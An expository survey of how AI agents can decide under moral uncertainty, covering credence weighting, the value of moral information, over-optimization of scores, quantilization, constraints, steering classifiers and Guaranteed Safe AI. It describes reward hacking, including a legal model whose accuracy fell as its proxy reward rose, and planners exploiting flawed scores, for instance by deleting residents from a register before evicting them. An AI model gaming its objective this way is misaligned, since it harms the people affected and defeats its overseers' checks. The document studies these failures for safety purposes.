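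The difference from the small example probably reflects how rarely Hal reaches the insulin. In the longer version, he has a 60% chance of dying at each step without it and a 20% chance of arrest on the way. The chance of surviving two steps and avoiding arrest is $0.4\times0.4\times0.8=0.128$, which equals the increase in non-acceptability. Most futures under the stealing plan seem to contain no theft, so the rule against theft adds little regret. Replacing that rule with one that permits theft with compensation lowered non-acceptability to 0.147, and Hal left the larger of two possible payments.

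The method has to compare every possible history of each remaining plan, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with a plan's length. Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

### Should credences depend on the situation?

So far the credences have been the same for every decision. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should vary with the situation. In their setting, credences represent how many people support each theory, and researchers usually measure this support with simplified dilemmas in which the results of each action are known. Someone who wants a machine to maximize welfare in such a dilemma may not want it to do so when its predictions are poor. This is a reasonable concern, given the problem of cluelessness about the distant future and how hard it is to forecast the effects of interventions.

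In Szabo and Modgil's example, a firefighting robot called FROBO has time to save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. The left room contains insulin, which may save many diabetics if a military blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. FROBO's initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological rule that it must help people in immediate danger. FROBO can't predict the blockade well in the time available, so Szabo and Modgil multiply its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1, but only when it evaluates the left room. The weights for that room become 0.06 and 0.4, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling to sum to 1. For the right room, they stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

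In this example, the adjustment doesn't change the decision. The left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under the rule, and the right room scores 0 and 3. With the original credences, the left room's total is 0.6 and the right room's is 1.2, so FROBO would save the patient even without the adjustment.

Szabo and Modgil prove that their method, which uses different credences for different actions, can violate the weak Pareto principle. This principle says that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking should too. In their example, FROBO is unsure between act utilitarianism and a two-level view, which uses rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. The two-level view has a rule for the right room, so the robot's limited computing power doesn't affect that evaluation. The other evaluations all rely on poor predictions, so the method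 multiplies their weights by 0.1.

| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level view | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, but the right room has the higher total because the two-level view gives higher numbers to both rooms and has more than twice as much weight for the right room as for the left. The general proof works the same way. If one theory gives action $a$ a higher number than a second theory gives action $b$, a suitable context can put almost all the weight for $a$ on the first theory and almost all the weight for $b$ on the second. Action $a$ then has the higher total even if every theory ranks it below $b$.

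Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, departments admitted women at higher rates than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. The theories correspond to the departments and the credences to the shares of applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation isn't necessarily a defect and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

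The comparison explains how the reversal happens, but it doesn't justify following the combined total. At Berkeley, the overall rates were misleading about how departments treated women, and the rates within each department were more informative. By analogy, FROBO should trust the verdict that both theories share. The reversal also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level view's scores changes none of its preferences, but the left room's total becomes 1 and the right room's becomes 0, so the left room now ranks higher. With ordinary credences, shifting one theory's scores by a constant can't change the ranking, because every action's total changes by the same amount.

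The main objection is that doubt about the facts isn't doubt about a theory. A utilitarian can already account for a poor forecast by using less confident probabilities. Suppose the insulin would save 30 people if the blockade continues and nobody if it ends. If FROBO thinks the blockade is 90% likely to continue, saving the insulin has an expected benefit of 27 lives, against one life for the patient. If FROBO learns that its hurried forecasts are no better than a coin flip, the expected benefit falls to 15 lives, and saving the insulin is still the better choice under utilitarianism. If better evidence put the chance at 2%, the expected benefit would be 0.6 lives, and treating the patient would be better. In each case, FROBO should correct the score. Reducing its credence in utilitarianism as well would count the same doubt twice and give more weight to the deontological rule, although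 FROBO has learned nothing in that rule's favor.

Szabo and Modgil could reply that a small robot may be unable to compute well-calibrated probabilities, so its "utilitarian" score may be far from what utilitarianism recommends. In that case, discounting the score is a rough substitute for a better forecast. This is a sensible reason to distrust a calculation, but it supports using the same set of weights for both rooms. For example, multiplying both theories' weights by 0.1 for both rooms leaves the credences at 0.6 and 0.4, and the left room wins by 2.2 to 1.2.

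Some of their other factors fit the proposal better. Whoever banned vehicles from a park probably didn't anticipate an ambulance coming for an injured person, so someone who follows rules because they usually lead to good results has reason to trust the ban less in that case. This is doubt about whether the rule is a good guide to what matters, which is closer to doubt about a theory.

### What it is worth to learn before acting

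An agent can also try to reduce its moral uncertainty before it chooses. MacAskill and colleagues value moral information the same way as factual information, by how much it is expected to improve the decision. Suppose the dam authority could find out for certain which of its three theories is true. With credences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and the raw scores, it would build if either of the first two were true but not if the third were, for an expected score of 250 + 30 + 0 = 280. Without the information, it would build, for an expected score of 220, so the information is worth 60. With the scaled scores, it wouldn't build without the information, and learning the truth would be worth 0.4. How much the authority should spend on studying ethics therefore also depends on the choice of units, which remains unsettled.

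Their example is a foundation with $10 million to donate. It can pay for malaria prevention, which provides 100,000 years of healthy human life, or for a campaign that gets 380 million hens out of cages. Its director is 99% sure that leaving the cages does nothing of moral value for the hens, and gives 1% credence to the view that each hen's improvement is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaign's expected benefit is then equivalent to 38,000 human years, so malaria prevention is the better choice. But if the hens do matter, the campaign is worth 3.8 million years, which is 3.7 million more than malaria prevention. Finding out for certain has a 1% chance of gaining those 3.7 million years, so it is worth 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through malaria prevention. Nobody can become certain about ethics, and partial information is worth less, but the example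 shows how much a decision can depend on a moral question that few donors investigate.

In "Cake or Death", an earlier example that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or kill three of them, but it can ask before acting. Baking has a reward of 1 if baking is right, killing has a reward of 3 if killing is right, and wrong actions have a reward of 0. If both possibilities are equally likely, the expected reward is 0.5 for baking immediately, 1.5 for killing immediately, and 2 for asking first. Asking is the best policy, but an agent that couldn't ask would kill, only because killing has the larger reward. Knoks and Slavkovik object that maximizing expected reward doesn't make a policy moral. That seems right, but an agent that doesn't know which moral theory is true can't just follow the true one, so MacAskill and colleagues distinguish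 what is appropriate given one's uncertainty from what is right.

Learning can also mean working out what one's values imply about more specific options. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that such reflection has strictly positive expected value if it takes no time or other resources. Suppose an option seems worth 10 and the alternatives are worth less than 6. There are two ways to carry out the option, and the agent thinks reflection is equally likely to show that each is worth 6 or 14, independently of the other. The chance that at least one is worth 14 is three quarters, so the better one is worth $\tfrac34\times14+\tfrac14\times6=12$ on average. Reflecting before choosing therefore gains the agent 2 on average, because it can pick the better way.

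If each round of reflection involves some loss and is expected to help less than the round before, the agent should continue as long as the next round's expected gain exceeds its loss. With expected gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and a loss of 0.6 per round, it should reflect twice, for an expected net gain of 1.8.

Sometimes reflection makes a common unit unnecessary. Suppose the dam authority realizes that, as part of building the dam, it could pay the 100 residents enough that they move willingly. Funding the payments lowers the wellbeing of each of the 1,000 beneficiaries by 0.5 units, whether or not the dam holds, and the residents end up no worse off.

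| Option | Total wellbeing | Loss-weighted | Forced removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build and evict | 1,250 | 150 | −100 |
| Build and pay residents to move | 1,250 | 1,050 | 0 |

The new plan is at least as good as both of the others under every theory and better under at least one, so the authority can choose it regardless of its credences or how it scales the scores. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has some chance of revealing such an option if the agent's uncertainty allows for one, but it may instead reveal only more ways to make the same trade-off.

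Their results assume that the value an agent currently assigns to an option equals the average of the values it expects to assign after reflection. This assumption fails if the agent expects an adviser to persuade it to undervalue promises, and the agent may then have good reason not to take the advice.

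## What goes wrong when the scores are used to choose, and can less be scored?

An agent with a combined score for every plan will pick the plan with the highest score. But a plan can get the highest score because it is good or because the agent has overestimated it, so the chosen plan tends to have an unusually large error in its favor.

Suppose every plan is worth 0 and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score is about 1.5 among 10 plans, about 3.2 among 1,000, and about 4.9 among a million. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan therefore expects a gain, even though the plan is worth 0.

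A larger search still finds a better plan if the plans differ in true value. Suppose their true values, like the scoring errors, have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring plan out of 10 then scores about 2.2 and has a true value of about 1.1, while the highest-scoring plan out of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3. Error makes up half of the score in both cases.

When an agent combines several theories, most of the error in its combined scores comes from the theory under which it scores plans least accurately. Suppose it gives two theories equal weight, and its scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 under the first theory and 3 under the second. On average, 90% of the overestimate in the winning plan's combined score comes from the second theory. If that theory concerns the distant future, errors in forecasting that future will strongly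 influence the choice, even though the agent is no more confident in that theory than in the other.

### Plans that only look good

The results are much worse if a few terrible plans get very high scores. Suppose one plan in a million scores 10 but has a true value of −100. All other plans are scored exactly, and their true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Plans searched | Chance that the search includes a terrible one | Average true value of the winner |
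|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | 10% | −5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −61 |

A developer who checked the scores of 10,000 random plans would probably find them all correct, but using the same scoring method to search a million plans would lead to disaster.

An error in any part of the score can produce such a plan. Suppose the dam authority's flood model treats all the rock in the valley as equally strong. The error may not matter much to someone comparing three sites. But a planner that compares 100,000 designs will favor those that save money by resting on weak rock, because the model predicts no extra risk for them.

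The feature map that counts only registered residents also becomes more dangerous. A planner with enough options may find a plan that gets a removals score of 0 by deleting people from the register before evicting them.

The value function may be wrong even if the predictions and features are perfect. The removals function gives deaths no weight, so it gives a planner no reason to reject a cheap dam in an empty valley, even if the dam is likely to collapse on a town downstream.

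The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "siren world" for a future that looks irresistibly attractive but hides something terrible. An unrestricted search for the most attractive future may find one even if nobody designed it, because a large enough set of possible futures contains some that would pass any given inspection while being full of suffering. In a milder case, people in a future that scores as high as possible on looking happy might spend their days telling visitors how happy they are. Adding a second inspection doesn't help much if the planner also searches for futures that pass it.

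*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, describes a design in which all these errors could occur. An AI learns a world model and infers from it the utility function of one person, its operator. It prefers simple utility functions that the operator's behavior would serve well. It then searches for the actions whose predicted trajectories have the highest utility. The proposal lists several ways this could fail. The search for the operator's goals might pick out a chess program or a thermometer instead, because their goals are simpler and they pursue them more effectively. The AI might also infer a utility function that fits the operator's behavior but is highest in futures the operator would reject. Ordinary behavior gives little evidence about such futures, and a powerful search for high utility would find them.

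### Evidence from rewards that models optimize

Developers of language models have studied this problem in practice. They often train a reward model, a network that learns which of two answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers it rates highly, or select such answers from several candidates. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the true quality of the answers rises and then falls as this optimization continues. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the problem persists whether developers train against a reward model, train directly on the preferences or only select among finished answers. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

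How much optimization a reward model can bear depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat this as a selection problem, in which the true quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average improvement over the original model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

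Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question, and $K$ is the maximum Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed between the optimized model and the original. More optimization therefore stops helping once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, and extra comparisons raise that limit very slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

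To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller models on its preferences. They used the small models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, then scored the picks with the large model. The highest quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$, and this relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the preferences contained no noise. A plain logarithm fit nearly as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both fits imply steeply diminishing returns. Human judges may be harder to imitate than another network.

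Optimization can also make a model worse than it was before training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy for correct answers. Its accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. As early as steps 15 to 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on a smaller set of questions fell from 50% to 33%.

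None of these experiments had an agent score whole futures under moral theories. But answers are much easier to check than futures, so there is little reason to expect moral scores to hold up better.

### When more search does no harm

Whether more search helps depends largely on how common very large errors in the scores are compared with very large true values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three cases. If very large true values are more common, a very high score is usually a sign of a very good option, and more search remains useful. As large errors become relatively more common, more search first becomes useless and then harmful. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

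*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a related point by writing a reward as a weighted sum of a true part and a spurious part. The true part can dominate under mild optimization, but the spurious part may dominate when optimization is aggressive. Optimizing a reward that looks predictive in training can therefore still lower the rate of acceptable results.

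Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a sufficiently capable agent, harm is the normal case. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed function of outcomes. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the result of acting at random and the much worse result of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. A robot that moves at random falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world. To avoid catastrophe, the agent's objective $\hat r$ must contain at least this much information about the designer's true preferences $r^*$:

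$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The average result of pursuing the best arbitrary goal is $\bar V$, with standard deviation $\bar\sigma$, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. The number $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one exact outcome, averaged over possible environments. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits. One yes-or-no judgment supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need over two billion judgments.

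The result relies on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences generalize. Someone who objects to torture in one future objects to it in billions of others. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the number of bits would still be huge. That argument assumes that an agent can attain either every outcome in a group or none of them, which seems implausible for broad groups. An agent can almost always bring about some future without torture, even if it can't bring about a particular one. The theorem's warning therefore applies better to preferences with complicated details than to those with a simple pattern.

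They also prove that weaker optimization can help. For any amount of information, however small, there is an objective containing that much information that does better than acting without information when it is optimized to some limited degree, as long as the uninformed options are not all equally good. The theorem doesn't specify how much optimization is right. In the table above, the right amount was roughly a thousand plans, but finding it required knowing how common the terrible plans were.

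### Shrinking uncertain scores

An agent can correct for selection by moving each score toward what it would have expected before evaluating the plan. If plans are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_v$, and the score $s$ has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, the best estimate of the plan's value is

$$\hat v=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\;s$$

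Suppose $\sigma_v$ is 5. Repairing an old dam scores 10 with an error of 2, and building a new one scores 14 with an error of 5. The estimates are 8.6 for the repair and 7 for the new dam, so the agent should choose the repair. Aouad and colleagues show that in their model, an agent that chooses by such estimates doesn't overestimate the value of its choices on average, however hard it searches.

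Shrinking the scores requires more from the world model, which must now estimate how uncertain each score is. If all the errors are equally large, shrinking changes the agent's expectations but not its choice. It also corrects only for kinds of error that the designer has allowed for. In the example with terrible plans, halving every score would leave those plans on top, with a score of 5. An agent that knew one plan in a million was terrible would be almost certain that a plan scoring 10 was terrible, because plans that deserve a 10 are far rarer than that. But a designer who has never thought of deleted residents can't say how often they will occur.

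### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor's method, quantilization, limits the damage from errors that nobody has thought of. *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that a quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10%, say, of the distribution.

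If the quantilizer picks from the top fraction $q$, it is at most $1/q$ times as likely to take any given action as the original distribution is. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[c]$$

If one in 1,000 of the plans that human planners would propose involves a hidden eviction, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ will choose such a plan at most one time in 100. The bound holds even if nobody defines or detects evictions, so it also covers wrongs that matter only under a moral theory the designer left out. In the example with terrible plans, picking from the top-scoring 0.1% of all plans gives an average value of 3.3, whereas picking the highest-scoring plan gives −100.

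*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent explores, then picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose there are 10,000 states with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100 of them falsely show a reward of 1. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent picks from those 100 and about 1,000 states whose true reward is above 0.9, so it has about a 9% chance of ending up in one of the 100. An agent that picked the state with the highest observed reward would almost certainly end up in one of them.

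The method still needs a world model to rank the actions, though the ranking can be unreliable at the very top. The method's main weakness is the original distribution. If people commonly do something wrong, the bound lets the quantilizer do it even more often. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from and how anyone would choose $q$, since lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. It also notes that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize.

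Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. An agent that makes ten choices in a row with $q=0.1$ can be $10^{10}$ times as likely as a person to carry out some harmful sequence. If it ranks whole plans and chooses once, the factor is only 10, but it needs a distribution over whole plans.

*When to use quantilization* splits an action's value into a part the designer wrote down and a hidden part, and works out when quantilizing is the right method. If the hidden part can only be negative and has no lower limit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, although the best value of $q$ may be 1, which means imitating people. Suppose people's hidden losses average 0.1. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ could have hidden losses averaging 1, so it has a better guarantee than imitation only if it improves the written part by more than 0.9. If hidden losses have a known limit, maximizing may be better. If the hidden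 part can be hugely positive as well as hugely negative, only imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might drop an ordinary habit whose huge benefits nobody wrote down.

### Constraints on a few features

Instead of ranking all futures, a designer can specify a set $C$ of permitted ones and let the agent pursue its task within that set. The agent may then choose only plans that satisfy

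$$P(\tau\in C\mid a)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon$$

If $C$ excludes futures with forced removals, the authority can't evict anyone to increase total wellbeing. The world model has to predict removals and whatever the task requires, but no one has to compare removals with wellbeing. A small positive $\epsilon$ keeps one-in-a-billion risks from ruling out almost everything.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, builds an agent that learns which moral demands apply. A simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It can push people off the bridge by colliding with them, and people may fall into the water and drown. The robot learns default rules from a moral judge. If it passes a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to stop, and it adds the rule that a person in the water is a reason to attempt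 a rescue. In practice the judge would be a group of stakeholders, but the experiments used a program. The robot also learns from the judge's feedback which duty comes first when two conflict.

A technique called shielding keeps the robot from pushing people by blocking any action that would do so. The robot also has a duty to rescue people, which blocking actions can't fulfill, so a separate network learns how to carry out a rescue. The robot needs to recognize people and predict collisions, which is far less than a full moral evaluation requires. But the designer has already decided which facts the rules can mention. If the robot's description of the scene doesn't include whether someone in the water is in trouble, no feedback can teach it to tell a swimmer from a drowning person.

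Choosing the highest-scoring plan can also select for errors in the constraints. Suppose 1,000 of a planner's most rewarding plans break a rule, and the detector misses 1% of violations. About ten of these plans will get through, and they may well score higher than every plan that follows the rule.

### Steering agents away from wrongdoing

A November 2025 experiment shows what happens when imperfect detectors guide choices. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of the text games in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, whose scenes have labels for ethical violations. They first trained one agent per game to earn as many points as possible. Separately, they trained classifiers on other games to recognize attributes such as deception, killing and stealing in an available action. When an agent played, they mixed its own choice probabilities with probabilities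 that favored actions a classifier considered innocent:

$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

The agents needed no retraining, and a user could change the attribute or its weight $\alpha$ at any time.

| Agent | Points (% of those available) | All violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Same agent, $\alpha=0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 |
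| Same agent, $\alpha=1$ | 11.9 | 95 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 |
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Guided by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 |

Steering with $\alpha=0.5$ reduced violations by 38% but lost 47% of the points. At $\alpha=1$, where the classifier makes every choice, the agent earned no more points than random play. An older method, which penalizes harmful actions during training, reduced violations by 35% and lost only 7% of the points, but it requires retraining the agent whenever the values change.

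The totals probably overstate what the classifiers achieved. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the original agents toward wrongdoing with $\alpha=0.2$, total violations still fell from 162 to 108, almost the same as the 106 they got by steering away from it. So most of the improvement at that weight can't be due to ethical guidance. Mixing probably makes the agent's play more random, and random play involves fewer violations than skilled play in these games.

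The results for individual attributes are better evidence. With $\alpha=0.8$, steering against deception put it at 71, and steering toward it put it at 159. For killing, the figures were 74 and 144. The classifiers can therefore change specific behavior, although they raise many false alarms. The killing classifier flagged 94% of killings, but only about one in nine of the actions it flagged was a killing, because killings are rare among the available actions.

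Reducing one wrong sometimes increased another. Killing tended to go down when deception and spying went up, probably because many scenes let the player lie to someone instead of killing them. That may be an improvement under most moral theories, but an agent with a classifier only for killing cannot judge whether it is. The experiment also left out broken promises, which are less common in the games, so an agent steered on every attribute in the experiment could still break promises freely.

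### Guaranteed Safe AI and the word "harm"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design meant to give stronger assurance than tests can. It combines a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

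The specification doesn't rank all futures. Dalrymple and colleagues require that it be possible to satisfy it completely, so that an AI has nothing to gain by pushing further. They sort specifications into eight levels by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | Specification | What identifies the moral features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A panel of people judges the system | The judges |
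| 2 | Ordinary language | An AI model that nobody can inspect |
| 3 | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Formal definitions of simple facts |
| 4 | Logic with learned concepts | Neural networks inside the formula |
| 5 | Parts that an AI writes and people audit | The audited parts |
| 6 | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Formal definitions of difficult concepts |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | A complete theory of what people want |

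The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but it can do this without predicting exactly what people will do. For example, it can list everything a pedestrian might do in the next two seconds, and the verifier then has to show that the car is safe in every case. This works well for short periods and simple facts. Over the lifetime of a dam, people might do almost anything, so requiring a proof that covers every possibility would probably rule out building any dam.

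Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least states them. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate models must be possible. That seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, in a form no one can audit.

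They also expected AI to automate much of the work of writing proofs, which looks far more plausible in late 2026 than it did in 2024. But better proofs don't settle what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases, and warn that simpler substitutes may fail once an AI optimizes against them. Existing formal definitions of harm need a default for comparison, and moral theories differ on what that default should be.

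Two of their examples show when a narrow specification avoids this difficulty. A DNA synthesizer that can't produce any sequence on a list of pathogens needs no concept of harm, since a computer can compare sequences letter by letter. A synthesizer that must refuse any sequence someone could use to make a pathogen or a poison needs a model of how molecules cause disease, and perhaps also of what its customers intend. The first specification is easy to verify but misses dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

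The same choice arises for the dam. If "forced removal" means that officials carry people out of their homes, camera footage would almost be enough to verify it, but the authority could get around the specification by cutting off the valley's water until everyone leaves. If it means that people leave against their will, the specification covers that plan too, but the world model has to represent what people want and what pressure they are under. A narrow specification removes the need to weigh removals against wellbeing or find a common unit for them, but it still needs a reliable feature for each moral word it contains.

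### Leaving hard cases to people

An agent could also decide the easy cases itself and refer the hard ones to people. For example, the dam authority's program could report that the theories disagree about whether to build and let the authority decide. Marklund and colleagues similarly suggest that agents keep learning what people want while they work instead of pursuing a fixed objective.

This requires the agent to recognize hard cases, and the most dangerous errors can make them look easy. If the feature map leaves out the unregistered residents, no theory counts against the dam, so the program would go ahead without asking anyone.

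The people the planner asks also need to know the relevant facts about a plan, because their answers reflect what they believe about it, which may be false. A planner that searches a million futures can show them only a few. If it shows the highest-scoring ones, it shows those most likely to contain errors that raise their scores. It would be safer to include some ordinary plans for comparison and to have people investigate the valley itself, not just the planner's description of it.
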